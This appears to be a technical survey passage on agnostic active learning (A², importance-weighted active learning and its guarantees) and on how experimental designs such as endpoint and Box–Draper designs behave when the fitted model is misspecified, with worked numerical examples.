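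The learner does not need to estimate f, so it can find a nearly best predictor without learning how good that predictor is. Balcan and colleagues call this property "almost contradictory". *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) describes the same comparison inside the disagreement region as the basis of almost all agnostic active learning algorithms that aim for accuracy on a single distribution.

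Within each round of A², the labelled points are a random sample from the disagreement region, so standard bounds from passive learning apply to them, whatever the distribution of labels. Each time the algorithm computes a new set of bounds, it lowers the permitted failure probability, to δ/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th set. These values add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no bound ever fails. In that case the best predictor is never eliminated, because its lower bound is no higher than its true error, which is no higher than any other predictor's true error, which is no higher than that predictor's upper bound.

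A² is also guaranteed to need at most roughly twice as many labels as a passive learner that relies on the same bounds. Those bounds are very loose, however. For thresholds, the one that Balcan and colleagues use requires about 89,000 labels to estimate every error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, although with only 400 labels the observed error of any one cut-off has a standard deviation of at most 0.025. The algorithm must also determine where all the surviving predictors agree, which can take enormous computation for a rich class. Balcan and colleagues presented their results as a proof of possibility and left efficient computation as an open question.

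### Importance-weighted active learning, step by step

Beygelzimer and colleagues presented importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), a stream algorithm, in 2009, three years after A². They wanted a method that works with other measures of error and can use existing learning software. IWAL measures error with a loss l, a number between 0 and 1 for how bad a prediction is once the label is known. The 0–1 loss, for example, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

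For each point in the stream, the learner does the following:

1. It receives the unlabelled point x.
2. It computes a query probability p from x and from the record of earlier points, labels, probabilities and coin flips.
3. It flips a coin that lands heads with probability p. On heads, it requests the label y and stores the labelled point with the importance weight 1/p. On tails, it moves on without the label.
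4. It refits, by choosing the predictor with the smallest total weighted loss on the stored points.

Beygelzimer and colleagues note that any passive learning algorithm that accepts weights can do the refitting.

Step 2 allows many rules. The main one, which they call loss weighting, keeps a set of surviving predictors as A² does and sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two survivors at x:

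p = max [l(f(x), y) − l(g(x), y)],

where the maximum runs over all surviving f and g and both possible labels y. The learner does not need to know the label for this, since it tries both.

Suppose that predictions are numbers between −1 and 1, labels are −1 or 1, and the loss is half the distance between them. At one point, the surviving hypotheses' predictions range from 0.2 to 0.6. Their losses range from 0.2 to 0.4 if the label is 1, and from 0.6 to 0.8 if it is −1. The spread is 0.2 either way, so the learner requests the label with probability 0.2 and gives it a weight of 5. At another point, the predictions range from −0.7 to 0.9, so the spread in losses is 0.8. The label there could better separate the hypotheses, so the learner requests it with a higher probability, 0.8, and gives it a weight of 1.25.

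With 0–1 loss, the spread is 1 if any two surviving hypotheses disagree on a point and 0 if they all agree, so the learner requests every label in the disagreement region and none outside it.

After each point, the learner eliminates any remaining hypothesis whose average weighted loss exceeds the smallest by more than a slack Δ, which shrinks as more points arrive.

### Why the weighted loss is unbiased

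The learner weights the stored labels because they are not a fair sample. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 30% of the points in the middle fifth of an interval and on 5% elsewhere, so its true error is 10%. Out of 1,000 points, the learner labels all 200 in the middle and a random tenth of the other 800. In a typical run, it finds 60 errors among the 200 middle labels and 4 among the 80 others. The raw error rate is 64 out of 280, or 23%. If each label from outside the middle gets a weight of 10, the weighted count is 60 + 40 = 100 errors out of 1,000, which matches the true error of 10%.

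This works in general. After T points, IWAL's estimate of a predictor's expected loss L(h) is

L_T(h) = (1/T) Σ (Q_t/p_t) l(h(x_t), y_t),

where Q_t is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. Take one term of the sum, and fix the point x_t, its label y_t and everything that happened before. Only the coin is still random, and Q_t has an average of p_t. The average of the term is therefore

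(p_t/p_t) l(h(x_t), y_t) = l(h(x_t), y_t),

which is the loss the learner would have recorded if it had bought the label for certain. Averaging over the random draw of x_t and y_t gives L(h). This holds for every term, so the average of L_T(h) is L(h).

p_t cancels whatever value y_t has, whether the labels follow a straight line or a parabola, come from a careless annotator, or are random. The choice of p_t can also depend on earlier labels, so adaptive selection does not bias the estimate. The proof in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) requires that, given the point and the past, the coin flip is independent of the current label, and that p_t is above zero. The learner can meet both conditions because it sets p_t and flips the coin.

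Least squares is unbiased in optimal design because the true function has the assumed form and the noise averages to zero at every point, whereas IWAL's estimate of each predictor's loss is unbiased because of randomness the learner adds. None of the four steps requires a model of the labels, and the model class only provides the predictors to compare.

Loss weighting can set p_t to zero, but only at points where all surviving predictors have the same loss. This seems to violate the second condition, and leaving out those points does bias the estimate of a single predictor's loss. It does not bias the estimated difference between any two survivors, because their losses at those points are equal.

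### Two safety theorems

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a particular run, especially if some weights are large. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove two theorems that limit this error for a finite class with |H| members.

Theorem 1 applies to any rule for choosing the query probabilities, provided that none is below some fixed p_min > 0. For every distribution of points and labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted loss of every member of the class is within

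(√2/p_min) √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T)

of its expected loss. The limit goes to zero as T grows, so the refitted predictor approaches the best in the class. To prove this, Beygelzimer and colleagues follow the running total of each predictor's weighted losses minus their expected value. Given the past, each new term averages zero and is at most 1/p_min in size. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can drift.

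With 100 predictors, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 points, the bound is 0.041 if the learner requests every label, but 0.41 if query probabilities can be as low as 0.1. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees that the learner eventually converges, but the guarantee may be weak at a realistic sample size.

Theorem 2 covers loss weighting, and its bound does not involve p_min. For every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time T the best member of the class is still among the survivors, and the expected losses of any two survivors differ by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the value from the previous step. Any survivor the learner returns therefore has an excess error of at most 2Δ.

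Small query probabilities do no harm here because the rule sets p at each point to be at least as large as the difference in loss between any two survivors. Dividing that difference by p therefore gives at most 1. If two survivors' losses differ by 0.02 at a point where p is 0.02, the label gets a weight of 50 but changes the difference between their weighted totals by only 1.

The slack Δ is large enough that, with high probability, the weighted difference in loss between any two remaining predictors is within Δ of the true difference. When this holds, the best predictor's weighted loss exceeds the smallest by at most Δ, because no predictor has a lower expected loss, so the elimination rule keeps it.

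### How loose the bounds are

After t points, the slack is

Δ_t = √((8/t) ln(2t(t + 1)|H|²/δ)).

For 100 predictors, a failure probability of 0.05 and 10,000 points, the logarithm is about 31.3, and the slack is √(0.0008 × 31.3), or about 0.16. A predictor that is wrong 15 percentage points more often than the best one could easily survive at that stage. Theorem 2 guarantees only that the returned predictor's error rate is less than the best one's plus twice the slack, or about 0.32. If the best predictor in the class is wrong 5% of the time, the learner's choice is guaranteed only to be wrong less than 37% of the time.

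The actual random error is much smaller. After 10,000 points, the weighted difference between two given survivors has a standard error of at most 0.01, so the slack is about 16 standard errors wide. Some of that width is needed because the guarantee covers all pairs of predictors at all times. Much of the rest comes from Azuma's inequality, which uses the largest possible size of each term rather than its typical size.

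For the first 186 points, the slack is above 1, so the learner cannot eliminate anything, whatever the labels are. The slack falls to 0.01 only after about 3.4 million points. The theorems show that the method is sound, but someone who followed the formula literally would request many labels that are unnecessary in practice.

### What the theorems still assume

The agnostic guarantee requires each pair of a point and its label to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If the style of spam changes halfway through the stream, the learner may already have eliminated the predictor that would now be best, and loss weighting never readmits an eliminated predictor. A learner with a fixed pool can nearly meet this condition by drawing points from the pool in random order.

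"Arbitrary noise" therefore means any noise that is part of the fixed distribution. The theorems cover labels from an annotator who mislabels the same kinds of points every time, but not from one who changes the answers in response to which points the learner requests.

The loss must also be bounded, as 0–1 loss always is. Squared error has no upper limit when label noise is normally distributed, as in many regression problems, so the theorems as stated do not apply there unless the labels and predictions are capped. The class must be finite too, although Beygelzimer and colleagues say the argument for Theorem 1 extends to infinite classes of limited flexibility.

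A designer who assumes a model may put every measurement at the two ends of the interval. An agnostic learner doesn't assume a model, but it needs points drawn at random from the distribution on which its predictor will be judged. The experimenter can often check this sampling assumption or arrange for it to hold.

### The experiments of 2009

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested two versions of IWAL on data sets that were small for the time. For the first test, they took 2,000 training images of 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reduced each image to 25 numbers. The learner fitted a linear boundary with logistic loss. It requested fewer than a third of the labels and did about as well on 2,000 test images as a passive learner trained with all the labels.

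The learner in this test did not follow the theory exactly. Beygelzimer and colleagues replaced the proven slack with a bound of the form √(d/t), where d reflects the number of features, and a more optimistic 1/√t. They also simplified the set of survivors to ease computation. The result is evidence that loss weighting works in practice, but the guarantee of Theorem 2 applies to a slower and more cautious algorithm than the one tested.

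The second version replaced the survivors with ten decision trees trained on the first tenth of the data. The learner always requested a label if any two trees disagreed, and requested one with probability 0.1 if they all agreed. On the same digits, it matched passive learning using 65.6% of the labels. The full version of the paper also gives results for five benchmark data sets. In the table, the passive learner had all the training labels.

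| Data set | Labels requested | IWAL error | Passive error | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 2,000 |
| letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 6,000 |
| pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% | 230 |
| spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 1,380 |
| yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% | 500 |

IWAL lost most clearly on the letter data, where it made about 48 more mistakes than the passive learner while saving only a quarter of the labels. On spambase and yeast, it made about one more mistake each, a negligible difference. On pima, it made seven fewer mistakes in 230 cases, which could easily be chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that IWAL had reduced the number of labels in every experiment "with no sacrifice in performance", which is too strong for the letter data.

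The comparison also lacks a natural baseline, a passive learner trained on a random 40% of the adult labels. Such a learner might have done nearly as well as one trained on all of them. The table therefore shows that IWAL can do without many labels, but not how much of this is due to choosing them well.

### What has replaced the algorithm

In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Langford and two new co-authors gave three reasons for abandoning the set of surviving predictors. Keeping track of the set appears intractable for neural networks and decision trees. One mistake in the computation can also permanently eliminate the best predictor. Finally, labels collected using one set of survivors are a biased sample for anyone who later wants to fit a different class of predictors.

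Their replacement measures how much the error would increase if the prediction at each new point were changed. The learner finds the predictor with the smallest weighted error in the whole class, then the best one that gives the opposite answer at the new point. If the two errors are nearly equal, the data so far do not determine which answer is better, and the learner always requests the label. If the gap G between the errors is large, it requests the label with a probability roughly proportional to (1/G² + 1/G)(log k)/k, where k counts the points so far. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a request nearly four times as likely.

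The probability of requesting a label never reaches zero, so no predictor is permanently ruled out, and the stored sample gives unbiased error estimates even for predictors from another class. The learner needs only software that minimises weighted error, subject to at most one extra constraint. After seeing n points, its error bound is of the same order as that of a passive learner with n labels, for any distribution of labels.

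Other researchers have changed how the learner chooses among the disputed points. A point belongs to the disagreement region if any two remaining predictors differ on it, even if neither is a strong candidate. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* shows that on some problems, any algorithm that samples uniformly from this region performs poorly. Its method samples more often from points that help separate the strong candidates, and its label bound is never worse than those of the older methods, apart from logarithmic factors. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proposes another general algorithm, whose label count has the best possible leading term.

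Much of the later work reintroduces assumptions about labels, mainly to prove larger savings. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) traces this to results showing that, in the fully agnostic setting, active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning. A common remedy is a low-noise condition, which requires every predictor with nearly the lowest error to agree with the best one on nearly all points. *Interactive Machine Learning* notes that most theoretical guarantees for active learning rely on such conditions. It avoids them by letting the predictor abstain on uncertain points for a fixed penalty, and uses standard regression software to keep computation manageable. However, it handles a misspecified model class only as an extension of its basic setting.

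IWAL is now used mainly as a framework. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) uses the stream version, with a minimum query probability, as one of its main examples. The weighting is older than active learning, and statisticians now use it to estimate quantities as well as to train predictors. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits the basic estimator to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson and applies the weighting to statistics that average over pairs or small groups of observations.

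The method in that paper combines the weights with predictions from a machine learning model. For a simple average, the estimate is the mean of the predictions over all points, plus the weighted mean of the gaps between labels and predictions at the labelled points. If the model was trained on other data, poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, because the weighted gaps correct them on average. The model can also guide the choice of points, since the most efficient plan for an average is to request labels more often where the predictions are likely to be far off.

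The same problem arises when developers evaluate language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) considers a tester who has a large pool of unlabelled test inputs and can label only some of them. The tester can draw inputs with unequal probabilities, guided by a second model that predicts the missing labels, to estimate the tested model's average loss more accurately with the same number of labels.

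## What a wrong model does to the chosen points

The first difference between the two approaches is what happens when the model class does not contain the truth. An optimal design is optimal for one particular model class and may place every measurement where a misfit cannot show up in the data.

### A perfect fit to the wrong function

Suppose that the truth is x², the labels have no noise, and the designer assumes a straight line. The endpoint design puts half the measurements at −1 and half at 1. Every label is then 1, so least squares returns the constant 1. This line passes through all the data, but its average squared error over the interval is

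1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15,

or about 0.533. The best line, the constant 1/3, has an error of 4/45, or 0.089. The designer's line is therefore six times worse than the best one, and more labels don't help, since each of them is another 1.

Noisy labels do not reveal the problem either, because the fitted line passes through the average label at each end, whatever the true function is in between. Suppose that σ is 1, the true function is 0.1x², and the designer collects 10,000 labels. The fitted line then predicts about 0.1 at x = 0, with a standard error of 0.01, but the true value there is 0, so the prediction is off by about ten standard errors.

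### When the endpoint design stops paying

For a truth of a + bx + cx², the endpoint design gives a line with average intercept a + c, while the best line has intercept a + c/3. The squared bias B is therefore (2c/3)² = 4c²/9, however many labels the designer buys. Adding the variance of the endpoint design gives an excess error of

4c²/9 + (4/3)σ²/n.

Evenly spread points have almost no bias here, and their excess error is about 2σ²/n. The two are equal at

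n = 1.5σ²/c².

With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, this is 150 labels. The endpoint design is better below that number and worse above it.

| Labels | Excess error, endpoint design | Excess error, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0311 | 0.0400 |
| 150 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |
| 1,500 | 0.0053 | 0.0013 |
| 15,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0001 |

With a curvature of 0.1, the best line is never more than 0.067 from the curve, while a typical label is off by 1, so the bend would be too small to notice in a plot of the data. The bend still keeps the endpoint design's excess error at 0.0044 or more.

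By the same formula, the endpoint design does better with fewer than 150 measurements, despite the wrong model, and many experiments have far fewer. Halving the curvature quadruples the break-even number, to 600. The choice of design depends on the size of the misfit relative to the noise and the number of measurements, so a designer who expects small misfits and can take only a few measurements has good reason to ignore the misfits.

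The designer could also use the labels for the three-point test for curvature. The measured difference in that test has a standard error of √(4.5σ²/n), which is 0.17 at 150 labels, while the expected difference is 0.1. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the curvature about 9% of the time. The designer would need 1,800 labels, twelve times the break-even number, for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The test protects against large misfits, but a misfit too small to detect can still make the endpoint design the wrong choice.

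### The cause is covariate shift

In the example, least squares fits the measured points exactly, because the constant 1 has no error at −1 or 1. But the test points are spread over the whole interval. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift, which means that the points used for fitting and testing come from different distributions, while the relation between a point and its label stays the same.

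Covariate shift is harmless if the class is well-specified, because one function in the class is right everywhere and labels from any sufficiently varied set of points can identify it. For example, a designer who fits a quadratic to labels of x² at −1, 0 and 1 recovers the function exactly, even without a measurement at 0.5. If the class is misspecified, no function in it is right everywhere, and the best compromise depends on how much weight each point gets. The endpoint design finds the best compromise for the two endpoints, which make up a negligible part of the interval.

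A simple bound shows how the shift and the misfit combine. Let R be the largest ratio of the test density to the density of the measured points, and let G be the largest gap between the best line and the truth. Without noise, three steps give the bound:

1. No point counts more than R times as heavily in testing as in fitting, so any line's test error is at most R times its average squared error on the measured points.
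2. Least squares minimises the error on the measured points, so the fitted line's error there is no larger than the best line's.
3. The best line's error there is at most G², so the fitted line's test error is at most R·G².

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show that ordinary least squares can suffer this kind of amplification, and they construct a different regression method that avoids it.

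The bound can be much larger than the actual error. For the curve x², G is 2/3. If half the measurements are spread evenly and half are at the ends, R is 2 and the bound is 0.89, but the actual error is 0.20. If only a tenth are spread evenly and the rest are at the ends, the bound is 4.4 and the error is 0.45. If all the measurements are at the ends, R is infinite, so the bound is useless, although the error is only 0.53.

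Covariate shift makes bias possible, but even a large shift may cause none. The size of the bias depends on both the chosen points and how the truth departs from the model. A design with half its measurements at −0.577 and half at 0.577 is as unrepresentative of the interval as the endpoint design. But x² equals 1/3 at both points, so least squares returns the constant 1/3, which is the best line. This depends on the truth being a parabola. For x⁴, the same two points give the constant 1/9, while the best line is the constant 1/5.

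### How much damage a small misfit can do

Defenders of optimal design can reply that a nearly correct model does only limited damage, and that a good design keeps the damage small. Suppose that some member of the class, uᵀθ, is within e of the truth at every point, so that f(x) = uᵀθ + r(x) with r(x) never larger than e in size. Let the design give weight wᵢ to the point xᵢ, and leave out the noise. For any x, the fitted prediction then differs from uᵀθ by

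uᵀ(θ̂ − θ) = Σ wᵢ r(xᵢ) uᵀM⁻¹uᵢ

≤ e √(Σ wᵢ (uᵀM⁻¹uᵢ)²)

= e √(uᵀM⁻¹u) = e √d(x) ≤ e√p.

The first line substitutes the labels into the least-squares formula. The second holds because |r(xᵢ)| is at most e and a mean absolute value is at most the root mean square. The third uses Σ wᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ = M and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which guarantees that d(x) is at most p, the number of parameters, for a G-optimal design. The same argument with the signs reversed bounds the difference in the other direction. A misfit of at most e therefore adds an error of at most e√p, and the prediction is within e(1 + √p) of the truth everywhere.

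*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves a version of this for a learner who wants to find the action with the highest reward. Each action has p features, and the rewards are within e of a linear function of those features. The learner uses a nearly optimal design with about 4p log log p distinct actions, and the added error is at most e√(2p).

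The prediction variance of a G-optimal design is at most pσ²/n at any point, and the squared error from the misfit is at most pe². When n is below σ²/e², the bound on the misfit error is smaller than the bound on the variance. A curvature of 0.1 corresponds to e = 0.05, since the constant 0.05 is always within 0.05 of 0.1x². With σ = 1, the misfit bound stays smaller up to 400 labels.

The endpoint design also looks better if the largest error matters instead of the average. A misfit of up to e can move its predictions by at most e. With evenly spread points, the prediction at x = 1 can move by up to 5e/3, because the fitted slope magnifies errors there. An experimenter who knows only that the misfit is small, not its shape, can therefore defend the endpoint design on worst-case grounds. For the parabola x², however, the endpoint design does worse on both measures, with a largest error of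 1 against 2/3 for an even spread.

The guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. With 100 parameters, the prediction may be off by 11e. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for some sets of features, a learner who wants a smaller error needs an enormous number of queries. In their construction, one action has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0, yet a linear function comes within e of every reward, whichever action has reward 1. Even so, the features barely help, and the learner has to try the actions one by one. With 1,000 features, their lower bound is about 18 trillion queries for a permitted shortfall of 2e, while fewer than 8,000 are enough for a shortfall of about 91e.

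The √p disappears if the learner fits randomly drawn points and is scored by average squared error over the same distribution. The misfit then contributes on the order of e² to the error, and the noise on the order of p/n. This is the setting of passive learning, and agnostic learners are judged by the same kind of average. How much a wrong model matters therefore depends partly on whether the user needs every prediction to be good or only most of them.

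The defence also requires a value for e, and the endpoint data cannot supply one. It has to come from theory, earlier experiments or measurements elsewhere in the interval.

### Active learners that make the same assumption

Active learning is not automatically agnostic, because a method may choose points on the assumption that its model is correct. Cohn and colleagues assumed that the model's bias was negligible. In their closing discussion, they acknowledge that ignoring bias "can lead to significant errors" when it is not negligible, and they list methods that reduce bias as the most important direction for future work.

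The assumption worked well in their own experiments. They trained learners to predict the position of a simulated robot's hand from the angles of its two joints. One learner combined 60 normal distributions, enough to represent a smooth function closely. Its squared error with variance-minimising queries was consistently about a third of its error with random ones. They had also derived a correction for the difference between the chosen points and the input distribution, and found that omitting it had no appreciable effect on the problems they examined. This is expected if the class is nearly well-specified, so a sufficiently flexible model partly answers the objection. But a more flexible model has more parameters, which means more variance for the same number of labels.

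Sugiyama (2005), in *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, shows that the standard variance-minimising method is still justified if the model is only slightly misspecified, but he considers even this condition too restrictive in practice. The break-even formula suggests that this is because a fixed misfit no longer counts as slight once the learner has enough labels.

A similar problem arises in classification. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes data in four groups along a line. The learner must classify each point as plus or minus using a single cut-off, as in the earlier threshold example.

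| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | minus |
| Second | 5% | plus |
| Third | 5% | minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| Fourth | 45% | plus |

The best cut-off lies between the first two groups. It misclassifies only the left half of the third group, so its error is 2.5%.

The learner in this example uses a common method: it gets labels for a few random points, fits a cut-off, requests the label of the point closest to that cut-off, and repeats the last two steps. Most of the data is in the outer groups. If the learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that all ten come from those groups. In that case, the first cut-off falls about halfway between the outer groups, which is inside the third group, and every later request goes to a point in that group. The learner settles on a cut-off in the middle of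 the third group, which misclassifies the whole second group. Its error stays at 5%, twice the best attainable, even with infinitely many labels.

Like the endpoint design, the learner looks successful on the data it has chosen. Its cut-off makes no mistakes in the third group or the outer ones, and the learner never requests a label from the second. On 400 random labels, this cut-off would make about 20 mistakes on average and the best one about 10, so a passive learner would usually choose the best one. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more places to overlook a group.

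A learner can fall into the trap even if it keeps several predictors in contention. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes an early algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that requests a label whenever the remaining predictors disagree and drops every predictor the label contradicts. In the four-group example, the algorithm ends at the best cut-off if a label from the second group arrives before one from the left half of the third. If the order is reversed, it drops every cut-off to the left of the new point. All the remaining cut-offs label the second group minus, so the algorithm never requests a label from that group and ends at the wrong cut-off. This happens one time in three, because the second group is twice as large as the left half of the third.

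Dasgupta explains how a later agnostic algorithm avoids this problem. Like A², it drops a cut-off only when its error is clearly larger than the smallest one, so all cut-offs between the outer groups remain after a few labels from those groups. These cut-offs disagree about the second group, so the algorithm requests labels there. Where the remaining cut-offs agree, it uses their shared prediction instead of requesting a label, which cannot change how they rank by error.

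### Bayesian adaptive design under a wrong model

Bayesian adaptive design uses earlier labels to choose later points. The experimenter starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, measures at the point with the largest expected gain in information about them, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and repeats. The experimenter calculates the expected gain with the assumed model, and the updating never gives any probability to functions outside the class, so this feedback does not correct for a wrong model.

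In linear regression with known noise, the labels don't affect the choice of points. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues note in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that the sequence of chosen points approaches the D-optimal design, so for a straight line it has the same weakness as the endpoint design.

Their simulations had a quadratic truth, test points spread uniformly from 0 to 100, and 100 measurements in each of 1,000 experiments. When the experimenter fitted a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive design reached a low error faster than random sampling, and both ended near the best member of the class. When the experimenter fitted a straight line, adaptive design ended with a higher error than random sampling. The damage was larger when the misfit was larger, and a workshop version of the paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between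 the two. Here the chosen points were the same for every truth, so a larger misfit only increased the error that the same points produced, as with the term 4c²/9.

The harm nearly disappeared when the assumed label noise was much higher than the true noise. To check whether this was because the assumed noise had changed the chosen points, Sloman and colleagues kept the original points, changed only the assumed noise, and found almost the same improvement. Much of the improvement probably comes from how they measured error. They used how improbable the test labels were under the model, and assuming more noise reduces the penalty for getting the average wrong. The assumed noise level changes the fitted line only by altering the influence of the starting distribution, so a user who cares about squared error should not expect the same benefit.

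They found the same pattern in a simulated study of risky choices. The simulated person repeatedly accepts or refuses a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the experimenter selects each gamble from a list of 200. The experimenter assumes expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the choices followed that theory, adaptive selection learned faster than random selection and reached the same accuracy. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better, adaptive selection did systematically worse. Experimenters can use such designs to assess individuals, for example their willingness to take risks, so a biased estimate could lead to a bad recommendation. Sloman and colleagues advise experimenters to test for misspecification first and consider adding exploratory trials.

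Tang and colleagues studied how the misfit of the best member interacts with the estimation error, which is the distance from the best member to the fitted one. They call it error amplification when the two add up and de-amplification when they partly cancel.

In the running example, the two errors reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. At x = 0, the best line is 1/3 above the curve and the endpoint line is 2/3 above the best line, so the squared error is 1, while the squares of the two parts sum to only 5/9. At x = 1, the best line is 2/3 below the curve and the endpoint line is 2/3 above the best line, so the errors cancel completely. Over the whole interval, the two effects balance exactly because the class is linear. In a nonlinear class, the choice of points can make the total squared error larger or smaller than the sum of the squared parts.

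Tang and colleagues built a selection rule on this idea. It multiplies three scores for each candidate point:

- how much information the point should give about the parameters;
- how much it would bring the chosen points closer to the test distribution;
- how far the current fit is from a stand-in for the best member of the class, since a label there might correct an error that adds to the misfit.

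The experimenter needs a stand-in because nobody knows the best member in advance. The stand-in is a second model, trained to fit the labels while staying different from the first.

The experiments compared this rule with random sampling, standard adaptive design and a version that uses only the first two scores. The tasks were fitting a line to a quadratic, locating sources of sound, and choosing blood-sampling times for a drug. When the model class was misspecified, the full rule had the lowest error on all three tasks. It also chose the least representative points on the sound and drug tasks, which supports the view that covariate shift alone does not determine how much error a wrong model causes.

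The evidence that de-amplification causes the gain is weaker. The gain also appeared on the line-fitting task, where the class is linear and the amplification term is zero, so the third score must have reduced the estimation error there. The experimenter must also choose the rule's settings, and Tang and colleagues leave a principled way of doing so to future work.

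## Designs that allow for a partly wrong model

Some statisticians respond to these failures by keeping the simple model but treating it as an approximation. The idea goes back to *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (Box and Draper, 1959), published a year before Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their theorem. Box and Draper wanted experimenters to assume that the fitted model is "always to some extent incorrect" and to choose the points accordingly. Their advice is for someone who doesn't know the form of the true function and wants a polynomial that stays close to it over a region of interest, rather than someone who knows the form and wants to estimate its constants.

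### Variance plus squared bias

Box and Draper judge a design by the average squared gap between the fitted polynomial and the true function, which includes both variance and bias. They point out that an experimenter who considers only variance will measure as far out as the equipment allows, even where the simple polynomial no longer resembles the true function.

In the running example, the truth is a + bx + cx² and the learner fits a straight line. Take any design that is symmetric around zero, and let m again be the average of the squared x values. The fitted intercept is a + cm on average, while the best line has intercept a + c/3. The excess error is therefore

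(σ²/n)(1 + 1/(3m)) + c²(m − 1/3)².

The variance falls as m grows, but the bias is zero only at m = 1/3. If half the measurements are at −t and half at t, then m = t², so the bias vanishes at t = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. With this design, the fitted line equals the best line on average for any a, b and c, and its variance is 2σ²/n, the same as for an even spread.

The best compromise depends only on nc²/σ², which measures the curvature relative to the noise that remains after n labels. Setting the derivative of the excess error to zero gives

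6(nc²/σ²) m²(m − 1/3) = 1.

The table gives the solution for σ = 1 and c = 0.1, so nc²/σ² is the number of labels divided by 100. Excess errors are in units of σ²/n.

| Labels | Best distance t | Excess error at best t | At the ends | At ±0.577 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 5.78 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 1.98 | 45.78 | 2.00 |

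The endpoint design is the best two-point design on this interval only up to 25 labels. With 1,000 labels, when nc²/σ² is 10, the best points are near ±0.65. Always measuring at ±0.577 gives at most 1.5 times the smallest attainable excess error, whereas always measuring at the ends has no such limit. This is a good reason to prefer ±0.577 when the size of the curvature is unknown.

Box and Draper reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They guessed that bias and variance contribute about equally to the total error in a typical experiment, and found that the best spread is then 0.62. The best spread is 0.72 if the variance is four times the bias, and 0.58 if there is no noise. They called it a "somewhat remarkable conclusion" that the typical design is so close to the one that ignores variance. Mukhopadhyay and Khuri, in a review of response surface designs, describe the resulting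 advice as choosing a design that reduces bias unless variance dominates the error.

Box and Draper use "bias" more broadly than it was used earlier, because they include C, the part of the misfit that no design can remove. In their typical case, C makes up about 97% of the bias. That case requires a fairly large misfit, with nc²/σ² at about 20. At that value, the expected difference in the three-point test for curvature is about 2.1 standard errors, so the experimenter would have a fair chance of noticing the curve. Box and Draper admit that their notion of a typical experiment is not very precise. When nc²/σ² is well below 20, their formula puts the best points much closer to the ends.

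### Keeping the misfit visible

Measuring at ±0.577 limits the error caused by a wrong model but, like the endpoint design, cannot reveal that the model is wrong. Box and Draper therefore choose, from the designs with the smallest total error, one that is likely to reveal a poor fit.

This need not reduce precision. If the experimenter puts a sixth of the measurements at each end and two thirds at 0, m is again 1/3, so the fitted line is the best line on average and the variance is still 2σ²/n. The three-point test for curvature is also as precise as it was with equal thirds. Box and Draper's designs for several variables likewise add measurements at the centre to a pattern of outer points.

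### A cubic truth defeats the same two points

The points ±0.577 work because they match some averages of the uniform distribution. Box and Draper prove a general rule for fitting a polynomial of degree d₁ when the truth has a higher degree d₂. Whatever the neglected coefficients are, the bias is smallest if the averages of the powers of x, up to d₁ + d₂, are the same over the measured points as over the region. When a line is fitted to a quadratic truth, these are the averages of x, x² and x³, which are 0, 1/3 and 0 over the region. Taking half the measurements at each of ±0.577 gives the same values.

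If the true function is cubic, the design must also match the average of x⁴, which is 1/5 over the interval but only 1/9 at ±0.577. For x³, the best line has slope 3/5, but least squares on these two points gives a slope of 1/3, because x³ equals x/3 there. The excess error is 0.024, and more labels at these points do not reduce it.

An experimenter who expects a cubic can instead put 5/18 of the measurements at each of ±0.775 and 4/9 at 0. This design matches the average of every power of x up to the fifth, so it recovers the best line whenever the true function is a polynomial of degree four or less. Its variance is still 2σ²/n, since m is still 1/3. But for any finite set of points, some polynomial of higher degree is zero at every point and positive everywhere else. If that polynomial is the true function, least squares returns the zero line, which is not the best line. Box and Draper's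 method thus protects only against departures that the experimenter has specified.

### Bounding the size of the departure instead of its shape

Wiens (2024) recounts in *Jittering and Clustering* that Peter Huber took a different approach in a 1975 paper on straight-line regression. Huber treated the true response as the best line plus a remainder r(x). He let r have any shape but limited its size, then looked for the minimax design, the one whose largest possible error is smallest. Wiens extended the theory to regressions with many parameters.

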